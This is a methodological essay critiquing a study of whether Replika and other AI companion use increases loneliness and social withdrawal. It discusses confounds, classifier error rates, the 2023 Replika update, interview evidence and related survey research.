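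The researchers also report that Replika users' writing became more readable than that of the voice-assistant group, with "increased clarity and better structured language". But the Coleman–Liau index rose by 4.6% relative to that group, and a higher score means the text is harder to read. The regression estimate is 149, which would be a rise of about one and a half school grades. Earlier research links more complex writing to better wellbeing, so the change could still be a good sign, but it is not evidence of greater clarity. The index did not change significantly relative to the other two groups. The revised paper's conclusion still lists increased readability among the positive effects.

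## Whether Replika use caused the change

Yuan and colleagues write that their approach lets them "isolate the effects" of companion use from those of other technology. That goes further than their admission that the study cannot establish "true causality", but it has some support, because the main results hold against three quite different groups. A quirk of voice-assistant users, for example, can't have produced them alone. But the same 1,984 Replika users appear in all three comparisons, so anything unusual about them, or about the year after they joined a Replika forum, could distort all three in the same direction.

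### Life events around the start date

People often turn to a companion because something has just gone wrong. One man the Aalto team interviewed had lost his girlfriend and chose a celebrity persona on Character.AI that reminded him of her. If he had then started posting in a companion forum, the team would have counted his grief as part of his first year of companion use.

The researchers acknowledge that neither of the study's methods can remove the effect of such a recent loss. They give global news as an example of an influence that changes over time, but news is easier to account for because it also reaches the comparison groups.

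Life events such as losing a partner probably explain some of the gap, but they would have to be both common and severe to explain all of it. Suppose the share of people who had just lost a partner was ten percentage points higher among Replika users than in the comparison groups, and that an extra six of every hundred posts these people wrote in the following year were lonely. The Replika group's average would rise by 0.6 percentage points, about the same as the study's largest estimate for loneliness (0.58). Six extra lonely posts per hundred is a large increase to sustain for a year, since the usual level is about one per hundred.

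The bias can also work in the opposite direction. If someone installs Replika after a breakup but first posts in a forum six months later, their worst months fall in the "before" year, and any recovery would make the app look helpful.

People who joined the forums after September 2024 have less than a full year of follow-up, so the early weeks, when whatever led them to the app was still recent, make up a larger share of their record. This may affect more people, because if the team's data ended in February 2025, as its sample of forum posts did, everyone who joined after February 2024 had less than a year of follow-up. The problem matters less in the comparison with the no-AI group, which should have similar gaps because its placebo dates follow the same calendar pattern.

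### Who ended up in each group

The Replika group included only people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a post. Taking part in r/ChatGPT, r/ClaudeAI or one of two forums about Google's Gemini was enough to qualify for the ChatGPT-type group, so it could include someone who had once asked why Gemini wouldn't open a file. The study therefore compares people who had a companion they thought of as theirs with people who had discussed a chatbot at some point.

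De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 people recruited from Replika forums for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. On average, respondents rated their relationship with their Replika as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, and only close family scored higher. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which the researchers took as a possible sign that respondents were more reclusive than most people.

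Yuan and colleagues can correctly answer that a lasting difference in sociability cancels out when they compare changes, but their selection rule also depends on what people wrote later. The forum where the team searched for "my Replika" is one of the seven that define the start date, so nobody can have written a qualifying post before their start date. A person who asked one question about the app and lost interest would usually not count as a Replika user, while the comparison groups include many people whose interest in a forum was equally brief. The rule therefore favours people who went on to write personally about their companion during the same period in which the study measures their loneliness. The researchers don't discuss this. A fairer comparison might use people who wrote "my ChatGPT", or who described a general chatbot as a friend.

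The matching may also help explain why loneliness language fell so steeply in the comparison groups. The fall in the no-AI group is especially odd because its placebo dates are arbitrary and mark no particular event. This group's loneliness language was apparently about 30% lower in the year after those dates.

One possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose that 1.2% of a typical Replika user's posts express loneliness every year, and that the usual figure for other Reddit users is 0.7%. Matching on the earlier year tends to select comparison users who were also at about 1.2% that year. Some of them are always that lonely, but others were having a bad year. When the bad years end, the comparison group's average might drop to 0.9% while the Replika users stay at 1.2%, creating a gap of 0.3 percentage points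 that the app didn't cause.

Regression to the mean probably doesn't fully explain the result. The matching used more than 500 traits, so earlier loneliness had only a limited influence on who stayed in the sample. Regression to the mean should also have reduced depression and anxiety language in the voice-assistant group, but both rose. People who take up a companion at a low point should also recover somewhat, yet the Replika users' loneliness language stayed flat on average. If that language reflects how they felt, the lack of improvement is a reason for concern.

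### Posts about Replika itself

The flat line may partly reflect what Replika users were writing about. Yuan and colleagues do not report excluding posts in the Replika forums, all of which fall in the second year. Users therefore had companionship as a new subject to write about that year. A post that reads "I talk to my Replika when I have no one else around" might well get the label "lonely" even if the writer had felt the same for ten years and never had a reason to mention it.

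Whether this could matter depends on how much of their writing was in the forums, which the paper doesn't report. People in the team's r/replika sample wrote an average of 4.5 posts there over 25 months. Comments outnumbered posts by about ten to one in the companion forums studied in *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), so the average person in the sample may have written around 50 posts and comments in total. Before matching, people in the three comparison groups averaged between 630 and 1,060 posts and comments a year. If Replika users wrote about as much, a rough guess is that a twentieth of their posts and comments in the later year were in Replika forums.

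That twentieth would raise the overall share of lonely posts by 0.5 percentage points if the classifier labeled about 11% of Replika forum posts as lonely, compared with 1% of posts elsewhere. This would fit the flat line if Replika users' other posts became less lonely, as everyone else's did, and the forum posts offset that decline.

I don't think 11% is absurd for a forum about companionship, but there is some evidence against it. De Freitas and colleagues searched Replika forums for a list of explicit mental health phrases, including "I feel alone", and in January 2023 found them in only about one post in 800. A classifier that weighs every word will catch many more posts than a list of phrases, but to reach 11% it would have to catch about 90 times as many.

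The comparison with the ChatGPT-type forums partly addresses this objection, because people in that group also talked about a chatbot. But a thread about coding prompts contains few of the words that a loneliness classifier detects. An easy test would be to repeat the analysis without posts from the seven Replika forums. If the loneliness gap remained, the objection would largely disappear. If the gap vanished, there would still be some doubt, because people who had become lonelier might also choose to say so in a forum full of sympathetic strangers.

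### What a label of "lonely" can show

The classifier's 90% accuracy comes from a test in which lonely and ordinary posts were probably about equally common, as they were in the source data. Lonely posts are rare on Reddit at large, so a larger share of the posts labeled lonely there would be false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 posts, or 2%, are lonely, and that the classifier is right 90% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly label 18 of the 20 lonely posts and wrongly label 98 of the 980 others as lonely. Of the 116 posts labeled lonely, 98, or about 84%, would be false alarms.

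The real classifier seems to label only about 1.2% of everyday posts as lonely, so it can't be wrongly labelling 10% of them. But this doesn't show whether most of the labelled posts are by people who feel lonely or by people who used similar words.

False alarms distort a comparison over time mainly when their rate changes, and a formula shows by how much. If $p$ is the true share of lonely posts, $s$ the share of these that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of other posts that it labels by mistake, then

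$$\text{labelled share} = sp + f(1 - p)$$

With the numbers above, the labelled share is 11.6%. If the true share rises by one point, from 2% to 3%, the labelled share rises by only 0.8 points, to 12.4%. Constant error rates like these make a real change look smaller, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

If nobody becomes lonelier but a new topic raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 11%, the labelled share rises to 12.6%, which is more than the real increase produced. Because nearly all posts are ordinary, a small change in how often the classifier mislabels them can outweigh a real change in loneliness. In the Aalto data, a rise of about 0.6 points in the false-alarm rate among Replika users, relative to the comparison group, would produce the largest loneliness estimate.

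Yuan and colleagues concede part of this, writing that such measures "may misclassify, are context-sensitive, and can reflect training biases", and that the classifiers may miss distress in the language of marginalised groups. They add that the results are not diagnostic and that nobody should apply them to individuals. They defend the measures on the grounds that earlier work has validated them for studying populations. This is reasonable for depression, stress and similar measures. In the earlier campus study, labels from Reddit helped to predict an outcome outside Reddit, the number of students who sought mental health consultations. But that result concerns whole campuses over time, and it is weak evidence about whether one person who starts using new words has begun to feel worse.

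The evidence for the loneliness classifier is thinner. The team reports the classifier's accuracy on posts that human readers had labelled, but no comparison with how lonely the writers felt. The team could have tested this with the 18 interviewees, who all answered the UCLA loneliness questions and most of whom probably had social media accounts. Comparing their answers with the loneliness language in their own posts would have been too small a test to prove much, but it could have revealed a serious mismatch.

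Automatic labels on Replika forum posts should be treated with caution. When De Freitas and colleagues read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad, they found that 65 explicitly expressed sadness. Of 100 posts that they examined as related to serious mental health effects such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles. Their software was not the Aalto team's, and a person can be depressed without saying so. But the posts came from the same forums that the Replika group had just joined, and a simpler word-based classifier probably would not do much better.

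### The February 2023 update

A change to Replika in early 2023 further complicates the study. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content in the app. Luka tightened the app's age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Many users described heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the old version.

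To study the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues downloaded 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in January and February 2023, from every forum with "replika" in its name. Average daily posts rose from 93 before the update to 374 after it. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts containing the explicit mental health phrases rose from 4 in the 33 days before the update to 63 in the 26 days after it, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

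These are changes in the forums and not necessarily in individual people. When activity quadruples, many posters are newcomers or people who rarely spoke before, and the angriest users have the most reason to speak up. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work cannot establish causation. In a follow-up experiment, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. People who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning, compared with 8 for people who imagined no change. The experiment supports the idea that such updates hurt users, although people may be poor at predicting how they would feel.

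*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a later version of the research, which covers 54,861 posts and adds OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 in August 2025. In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. About one in five Replika posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health.

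Four of the five Aalto authors have since found that events like this affect measures similar to those in their own study. Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or shut down a companion, including the Replika update, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 such events. On average, signs of anxiety, stress and suicidal thinking rose immediately, as did the intensity of grief-related language. Loneliness language was not among the measures reported to rise immediately on average, but it rose more after changes that removed or heavily restricted the features people relied on for the relationship.

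The update came in the second month of the period from which the Aalto team drew its Replika users. The 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, which were unusually busy months, equal about 27% of the 47,923 posts the team collected from r/replika over 25 months. The two collections don't cover exactly the same forums, so the true share is probably lower, but a substantial part of the Replika group may have been posting during the crisis.

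A woman might have used Replika for two years and first posted in February 2023 because her companion had rejected her. The study would treat the day of that post as the start of her companion use, and would count her distress over losing the companion as an effect of having one. Distress over the update would also be counted this way for someone who joined a forum in mid-2022, because the update fell in the year after they joined. For someone who joined in mid-2023, it fell in the year before, but most such people had probably not yet grown attached to a Replika, so the biases would not cancel out.

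None of the comparison groups can correct for the update's effects, because it affected only Replika users. Yuan and colleagues mention the update when they discuss how relationships with companions end, but not as a possible influence on their results. They report no separate estimates for people who joined before, during and after it.

I doubt that the update explains everything. Even at the height of the crisis, fewer than one forum post in 100 contained an explicit mental health phrase, and forum posts were probably a small part of what people wrote. Signs of suicidal thinking rose by 6 to 14 posts per thousand across everything they wrote in a year. To cause that rise, the distress would have had to last for months, spread to other forums or trigger the classifier in many posts without explicit phrases. But even if the update caused only part of the rise, that would affect the interpretation.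 Harm from suddenly losing a companion is a real risk of relying on one, and it calls for different remedies than harm from talking to it every day.

### Stronger checks on the trends

The Aalto team checked the parallel-trends assumption only by eye, on curves plotted on a logarithmic scale. The regression equation uses the measures themselves, so it relies on a slightly different assumption from the one the team checked. If loneliness language fell from 2% to 1% in one group and from 1% to 0.5% in another, the lines would be parallel on a logarithmic plot, but the first group's drop would be twice as large in percentage points.

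A more informative check would estimate the gap between the groups month by month. In place of the single before-and-after term, the regression would include

$$\sum_{m \neq -1} \beta_m (T_a \times M_{m,d})$$

where $T_a$ is 1 for Replika users, as before, and $M_{m,d}$ is 1 if day $d$ falls in month $m$, counted from the start date. Each $\beta_m$ is then the gap in that month compared with the gap in the month just before the start date. If the trends were parallel, the values for the earlier months should all be close to zero, and a statistical test can check them together.

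The later months would be just as useful, because each explanation implies a different pattern. If people slowly withdraw from friends as they grow attached to a companion, the gap should widen over the year. If a breakup is the cause, the gap should jump around the start date and then shrink as the person recovers. If the new topic is the cause, the gap should follow the number of posts in Replika forums. Distress over the update should cluster in February and March 2023, regardless of when people joined.

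Researchers can also test for an effect where there should be none. The Aalto team could repeat its analysis with each user's start date moved six months earlier, using only posts from before the real start date. Any effect it found would have to come from something other than the app. De Freitas and colleagues did something similar for the February update. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after that update, but fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. This makes a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates a poor explanation, though it doesn't rule out every alternative.

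Two changes to the regression would also help. The first is to give each person a separate level in the equation, which currently has one only for each matching stratum. If the loneliest Replika users posted on more days in the second year, the group's daily average would rise even if no individual had changed, and separate levels for each person would largely correct for this. The second is to adjust for the similarity between one person's posts on different days, since the description of the regression doesn't mention such an adjustment. Three hundred days from one user contain much less information than one day from each of 300 users. Treating them as equivalent makes estimates look too certain, so some of the highly significant difference-in-differences results might be weaker than they appear.

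Random assignment would address most of these problems. Yuan and colleagues consider it "neither practical nor ethical" for a technology that people choose for such personal reasons. That is a fair objection to giving companions to people who don't want them, but it is less convincing against asking willing users to take a break, as Zhao and colleagues did with ChatGPT users. The February update is a reason for some caution even with willing Replika users, since a break may be painful for those most attached to their companion.

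## What 18 users said about withdrawing from people

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 AI companion users to learn whether they had stopped seeing their friends, which Reddit posts can't show. The claim that companions draw users away from other people, and the researchers' explanation of why, are based mainly on these interviews.

### Who the researchers interviewed

Between April and June 2025, the team advertised for companion users in Reddit forums and Facebook groups, including one called "Replika: Romantic Relationships". The recruitment form drew 573 responses. Only adults who lived in the United States and currently used a companion app were eligible. The researchers asked questions about the apps to catch people who merely claimed to use them, and dropped those whose answers were inconsistent. They then chose 15 people with a mix of ages, races and other traits, and added three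 more for the revised paper. Each participant spoke with the team by video call for about an hour and received a $20 gift card.

Ten of the first 15 were men, and nobody was over 50. All of them worked, all but one had a bachelor's degree or higher, and six were married or had a partner. Five didn't list Replika among the apps they used, and one of them used only My AI, Snapchat's built-in chatbot. The interviews record how a small group, using a wider range of apps, interpreted their own experience, so we can't use them to learn what happened to the 1,984 Replika users whose posts the team analysed.

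All 18 users averaged between 2.17 and 2.28 out of 3 on each of the three UCLA loneliness questions, close to the averages for the first 15. The interviewers asked why people had started using the apps, how their use had changed, how it affected their mood and what worried them about the apps. They also asked about effects on real-world relationships, so anyone who had withdrawn from friends could say so.

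### Three stages of attachment

Yuan and colleagues organised what they heard using a model of human relationships from Mark Knapp, a communication researcher. In his 1978 book *Social Intercourse*, Knapp described ten stages. The first five cover how two people grow closer, from an opening greeting to a public commitment such as marriage, and the last five cover how they separate. The Aalto team condensed the first five into three stages for people and their AI companions.

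In the experimentation stage, people try a companion out of curiosity, because friends use one, or because they have nobody else to turn to. One woman tried Replika after hearing friends talk about theirs, and found that the characters were fun and helped with loneliness. In the escalation stage, users give the companion a name and a personality, tell it more and rely on it more. By the bonding stage, the companion is part of daily life and the thought of losing it hurts. Some participants compared losing access to losing "something very precious".

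The benefits people described could appear at any stage. Many valued being heard by something that answered at once and never judged them, and one said the apps "make you feel like at least someone values [you]". Some rehearsed difficult conversations before having them in person, such as one with a supervisor at work, an example given in Aalto University's press release. One man said he mostly spent his time on social media, and that he and his companion argued with strangers online "like a team". Yuan and colleagues seem generous in counting this among the potential social benefits.

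The harms depended on how attached users were to their chatbots. New users complained of generic or robotic replies. More attached users faced disapproval from other people. One woman said that most people she told about the chatbots reacted badly, and one man's family and friends complained that he spent too much time with his. The researchers place social withdrawal mainly in the bonding stage.

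The stages are a sensible way to sort these accounts, but the team interviewed each person only once and didn't observe anyone moving from one stage to the next. The order therefore comes from people's memories and from the stage model itself. People who got bored with a companion after a week were ineligible, which makes the path from curiosity to attachment look more typical than it probably is.

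### The evidence for withdrawal

Aalto University's press release opens with the finding that seeking emotional support from a companion can, in the long term, "pull users away from important human relationships". Talayeh Aledavood makes a stronger claim in the release, saying, "Over time, people stop reaching out." The paper is worded more carefully, with withdrawal happening "in some cases" and a companion reducing the desire for real-life company for "some users".

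Yuan and colleagues quote only one participant, P9, under the heading of social withdrawal. In one quotation, she says she no longer sees the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". In the other, she says she has tried to put human connection first, but "it never really works", and she ends up alone in bed chatting with Replika.

P9 was between 18 and 24, had a job and was married or in a partnership, according to the table of participants in the first version of the paper, so she apparently had at least one close relationship. She credits Replika with teaching her to think before making decisions. She is also the user quoted on robotic replies, who said that it doesn't understand her fully as a real person would. P9 preferred Replika to friends even though she found it less understanding than a person, which suggests that its ease attracted her more than its quality.

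The rest of the evidence is thin. The man whose family complained may have been neglecting them, but he was evidently still in touch. In their discussion, the researchers write that "some deprioritized friends or family", but don't say how many. They also paraphrased quotations to protect people's privacy, so P9's exact wording is weak evidence.

Perhaps several of the 18 had withdrawn and P9 simply put it best. But suppose she was the only one. In a random sample, one case in 18 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 27% of users. This sample wasn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger. It's also easy to find one such person even when they are uncommon. If one user in 20 withdrew like this, the chance of meeting at least one in 18 interviews would be

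$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

Small interview studies are good for finding out which experiences exist and how people understand them, but they aren't meant to measure how common those experiences are. P9's account shows that some users see their companion as a reason to do without friends.

More importantly, the team interviewed no former users. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe relationships with companions losing their appeal or ending. This could bias the findings in either direction, because the sample leaves out both people who quit the app because their social lives had recovered and people who quit because it had made them miserable.

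### How an easy companion could make people seem like hard work

Aledavood says users withdraw because a companion's unconditional support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". A companion answers immediately and requires nothing in return, while a friend may be busy, misunderstand or want to talk about their own problems. Someone who gets used to the companion may start to find friends tiring, see less of them and rely on the companion even more.

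This combines two different ideas. *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959), by the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, argues that people judge a relationship by its rewards minus its costs. They decide whether to stay by comparing the result with the best alternative available to them, but their satisfaction depends on how it compares with what they have come to expect from relationships. An AI companion could change either the alternatives or the expectations.

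Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evening with friends is worth 6 points to a woman and takes 3 points of effort, for a net value of 3. Watching television has a net value of 2, so she goes out. Then she installs a companion app that gives her 4 points for no effort, and she starts staying in. Her friends are no more tiring than before, but the app is a better alternative. If her phone broke, she would go out again.

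Now suppose that after some months of effortless conversation, the same evening with friends seems to take 5 points of effort. Its net value is then only 1, less than television's. If her phone broke now, she would still stay at home. Only this second case fits the claim that companions make human contact seem harder. It is also more worrying, because deleting the app wouldn't immediately undo the damage.

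P9's account fits both cases. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) contains better examples of the second, from interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One man treated the chatbot Grok as "the perfect model" and said he now noticed real people's faults immediately when he talked to them. A woman had become so used to one-sided reassurance that she found it difficult to comfort anyone else. Friendship may actually have become harder for her, rather than only seeming harder.

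Higher expectations aren't always harmful, though. Her chatbot's attentiveness made another participant realise that her former boyfriend had never listened to her, and she decided to look for someone who would. If that makes her slower to start a new relationship, a study that counted relationships would record the delay as withdrawal.

Companions sometimes take effort, which is another problem for the explanation, since it relies on them being effortless. Of the 16 people Chen and Hiniker interviewed, 13 had had conflicts with their companion. One woman spent several days pleading with hers before it agreed to be her partner. After an argument with his mother, a man stopped confiding in his companion because it kept forgetting earlier conversations and he couldn't face explaining everything again. In Replika's early years, Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues studied 582 posts about mental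 health from r/replika and found that some users felt their Replika had needs and emotions of its own, which they had to look after.

Users may also have found contact with people difficult long before they started using the app. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants took their troubles to an AI because they were afraid of boring or burdening their friends. One admitted that she avoided talking to friends and family about her problems, "even though I probably should".

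### Other reasons people might withdraw, or not

The simplest alternative is that time with a companion replaces time with people. *Internet Paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and his colleagues, made this kind of worry famous. It studied 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have smaller social circles and feel lonelier. When the team followed up later, most of these effects had faded.

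A young woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said she had texted her Replika every night until she fell asleep, and during that time she stopped playing video games and joining calls with her friends. Another participant chatted from waking until bedtime and skipped classes to do it. But most regular users in the MIT survey kept their sessions under an hour, which leaves time for friends.

The neuroscientist John Cacioppo compared loneliness to hunger, an unpleasant feeling that pushes people to seek what they need. An AI companion that eases loneliness could therefore remove that push. In 2005, Wendi Gardner and other psychologists used the term "social snacking" for things like looking at photographs of loved ones, which partly relieve the need for company. According to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), the Stanford researcher Yutong Zhang has applied the idea to AI companions, calling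 them a social snack, if not junk food.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants described almost exactly this. After talking to her companion, she said, "I feel like I got my socialization for the day". This differs from the perceived-cost explanation because her need for company has already been met, so she could see less of her friends without finding them any more tiring than before.

Erving Goffman described in *Stigma* (1963) how people with a secret that could discredit them have to manage who knows about it. This takes effort and can make them avoid people who might find out. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study had artist friends who strongly opposed AI, so he told them he didn't use it, and he hated lying. Another said the worst part of his relationship was that he couldn't tell anyone about it.

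Yuan and colleagues treat stigma and withdrawal as separate harms, but stigma could be one cause of withdrawal. If so, news stories about how companions isolate people might slightly increase withdrawal by making users more ashamed.

**Practice.** Companions could also bring people closer to others. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in 1977 that people gain confidence mainly by succeeding at things, and it is easy to succeed at a conversation with a patient chatbot. For *Interpersonalized Affordances* (2026), Eom and Renner interviewed 20 users of companions and general chatbots in at least eight countries. One had built a game for rehearsing social situations with characters who related to others in different ways. Another said that opening up to an AI had made them "more hungry" for social interaction in general, the opposite of what the relief explanation predicts.

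These explanations can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times. They would be easiest to tell apart if heavy users gave up their companions for a month or so:

| Explanation | What should happen when a heavy user gives up the companion |
| --- | --- |
| Higher perceived cost | People still seem like hard work, so contact stays low at first and recovers slowly. |
| Time | Contact recovers quickly, but only if some of the freed hours go to people. Giving up another hobby that takes as long should work equally well. |
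| Relief | Loneliness rises first, and contact follows as the person looks for company. |
| Stigma | Users who were hiding the companion see more of the people they hid it from. Users whose friends never minded change little. |
| Practice | Contact doesn't increase, and it may fall among people who still relied on the companion for encouragement. |

Chen and Hiniker's interviews contain hints of the relief pattern. Seven participants had broken up with their companions, and five of them later went back. One man stopped because he was ashamed, but when his loneliness came back he returned to the app, "because then I do have a boyfriend", and did not turn to other people. A break might therefore need to last a while, or come with help in meeting people, to lead to more contact.

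General chatbots may also displace people, more by removing reasons to talk to them than by taking up users' time. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users stop using AI assistants, some asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. This probably matters less for Replika, which people rarely use for such tasks.

### What other users have described

Most of the themes in the Aalto interviews had appeared in earlier research. In a study published in 2021, Marita Skjuve and her colleagues interviewed 18 people who had become friends with a Replika. They used a different theory, in which relationships deepen as people reveal more about themselves, and found a similar path from curiosity to trust. The participants said that the relationship was rewarding and good for their wellbeing, partly because, as Yuan and colleagues note, they could confide in Replika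 without social risk. The participants also reported stigma and mixed effects on the rest of their social lives.

Two teams heard very similar things several years apart, which is some reassurance that the Aalto interviews aren't a fluke. The app had changed a lot in between, so the appeal of a listener who never judges doesn't seem to depend on how clever the listener is. But both teams spoke to people who were attached to their companions, so their agreement doesn't show how the average user fares.

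The studies differ on how people's relationships with AI companions develop. In the Aalto team's account, the final stage is bonding, in which the companion becomes an irreplaceable confidant. Skjuve's team described a last phase in which the relationship was stable and people often talked to their Replika less. Eom and Renner found both outcomes, and also people who stopped. One participant started by asking for a cookie recipe and ended up using several chatbots to handle their emotions. Another got married and now looked in on their companion occasionally, like "a little zoo that lives in my computer". A third analysed social situations with a chatbot every day for six months, then deleted the chat, having learned to do it alone.

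The people Chen and Hiniker interviewed included six whose relationships with an AI had ended, a group missing from the Aalto study. One had turned to a chatbot after a breakup with a human partner. As she recovered, she spent more time with her friends, and about two months later she deleted the app because she no longer needed the distraction. If the Aalto team had interviewed her in the first few weeks, she might have sounded like someone who was becoming dependent on the chatbot.

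The woman who gave up calls with her friends to text her Replika would have provided evidence of withdrawal if she had been interviewed that summer, but by her interview in the autumn, her story was evidence that the relationship had served as practice. It lasted between one and three months. She found that it lacked depth, turned it into a friendship and then ended it. When she started college soon afterwards, she was more confident and made many friends whom she thought she would otherwise have been too awkward to approach. She called the relationship "a trial run".

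P9 may have ended up the same way, or she may still be chatting with Replika in bed. Finding out would have required a second interview. Other researchers have followed users for longer. A 2022 study by Skjuve and her colleagues traced users through stages of self-disclosure and attachment, according to *Me and My Bot* (2026). Anna Hollis, a psychology researcher at Queen's University Belfast, exchanged messages with a single Replika user from May to October 2025. By the end, the woman had lost her companion to a faulty software update, according to a summary on the website a11y-paradise. Such studies can show the order in which things happened, whereas a single interview relies on the user's memory of it.

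Even repeated interviews wouldn't establish cause, because people can be wrong about why their lives changed. Eom and Renner say their participants' accounts can't show whether companions displace human relationships. A lonely user may blame the app for a withdrawal that began earlier, or credit it for friendships they would have made at college anyway. Many users also had few people to withdraw from. In the online discussions covered by *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people often described AI as a substitute for company they didn't have, though some warned others not to get hooked.

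Renwen Zhang, who co-wrote the Aalto study, has since offered a way to reconcile the accounts. In "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", published in Nature Human Behaviour in September 2026, she and two colleagues argue that researchers should ask who benefits from companions and who bears the risks, rather than whether companions are good or bad. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) sums up their argument by saying that companions serve as practice partners for people with rich social lives but replace human contact for people without them.

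The college student fits this well, since she had friends she could neglect and many new people to meet on campus. P9 fits less well, because she had a job and a partner and still decided that Replika was enough. If Zhang and her colleagues are right, data on jobs and marital status wouldn't show what put P9 at risk, and researchers would have to ask how much support people actually get from those around them.

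## Surveys and chat records of companion users

In surveys, people can report how lonely they feel, so researchers don't have to infer it from their Reddit posts. Surveying the same people several times can also give some evidence of whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months. People who felt lonelier went on to use chatbots more for social purposes. People who used chatbots more also went on to feel lonelier, but this link appeared on only one of the study's two measures.

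### Four surveys in a year

Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the past four months. According to Hedrih, social use included asking for advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. Between 26% and 30% of participants had done so at any one time, close to the 27% of internet-using American adults in Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Someone who asked ChatGPT whether to leave a job would count, as would someone in love with a Replika, so the results mostly concern ordinary chatbots rather than companion apps.

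Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated from others people had felt during those four months. They also used a broader measure of social connection, which tends to change less from one survey to the next.

In its simplest form, the analysis of a repeated survey uses two equations:

$$L_{t+1} = aL_t + bC_t + \text{other factors}$$

$$C_{t+1} = cC_t + dL_t + \text{other factors}$$

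Here $L_t$ is a person's loneliness in one survey, $C_t$ is their chatbot use in the same survey, and $t+1$ marks the next survey. If lonely people turn to chatbots and the chatbots have no effect, $d$ will be positive and $b$ will be zero. If chatbot use makes people lonelier, $b$ will be positive too.

Suppose two women both rate their loneliness at 4 out of 7 in January. One talks to a chatbot every week and the other never does. In May the chatbot user's rating is 4.6 and the other woman's is 4.2. The difference of 0.4 contributes to $b$. A single survey in May would also have shown that the chatbot user was lonelier, but not that the two were equally lonely in January.

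Regression to the mean can still distort this simple version, for example if the chatbot user usually scores 5 and answered in a good month. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with their own average over the year and testing whether someone who uses chatbots more than usual is lonelier than usual four months later. Folk and Dunn write that increased use predicted increased loneliness, which suggests that they made this kind of comparison.

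Answers to the question about emotional isolation predicted later chatbot use, and chatbot use predicted later answers to that question. On the broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn explains that a person's sense of connection is part of a stable self-image. She would expect chatbots to change it only subtly, if at all.

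That is reasonable, but the broader measure can still change. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected four months after a breakup, so any effect of chatbots on connection is probably smaller than that of a breakup. The result for emotional isolation may also be partly luck, since answers to a single question are noisy and the researchers looked for effects on more than one measure. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution in drawing strong conclusions.

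The surveys also provide some evidence on whether life events such as breakups could explain the Aalto results. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, relocations, new relationships and becoming a parent, and none predicted more chatbot use in the next survey. This counts somewhat against that explanation, at least for ordinary chatbot users. But someone who downloads an app the week after a breakup would report both in the same survey, so an analysis that looks for effects four months later could miss the connection. A list of events would also miss a friendship that slowly fades or a depression with no obvious cause, and either could increase chatbot use first and loneliness later.

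Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, 466 completed three, and about a third answered just one or two. The true effect would be larger than the estimate if people who became lonelier after using chatbots were especially likely to stop answering, and smaller if people who were happy with their chatbots were more likely to stop.

In earlier work, Dunn also found that people feel good, and even socially connected, right after talking to a chatbot. She sees no contradiction, and compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but make a poor diet. Users may therefore be right that the app makes them feel better that evening but wrong to think it helps them over a year.

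### What Character.AI users say and what they type

Most of Folk and Dunn's participants probably had no AI companion in the usual sense. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with characters that they or other users have made. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in 2026. The lead author is Yutong Zhang of Stanford University, and Robert Kraut, who led the *Internet Paradox* research in the 1990s, is a co-author.

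The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Every participant had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Besides answering the survey, 237 people donated their chats, which came to 4,664 conversations and 464,687 messages.

Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbot. The chats suggested that companionship was even more common. An AI model that summarised and sorted them identified people seeking emotional or social support in 80% and engaging in romantic role-play in 68%.

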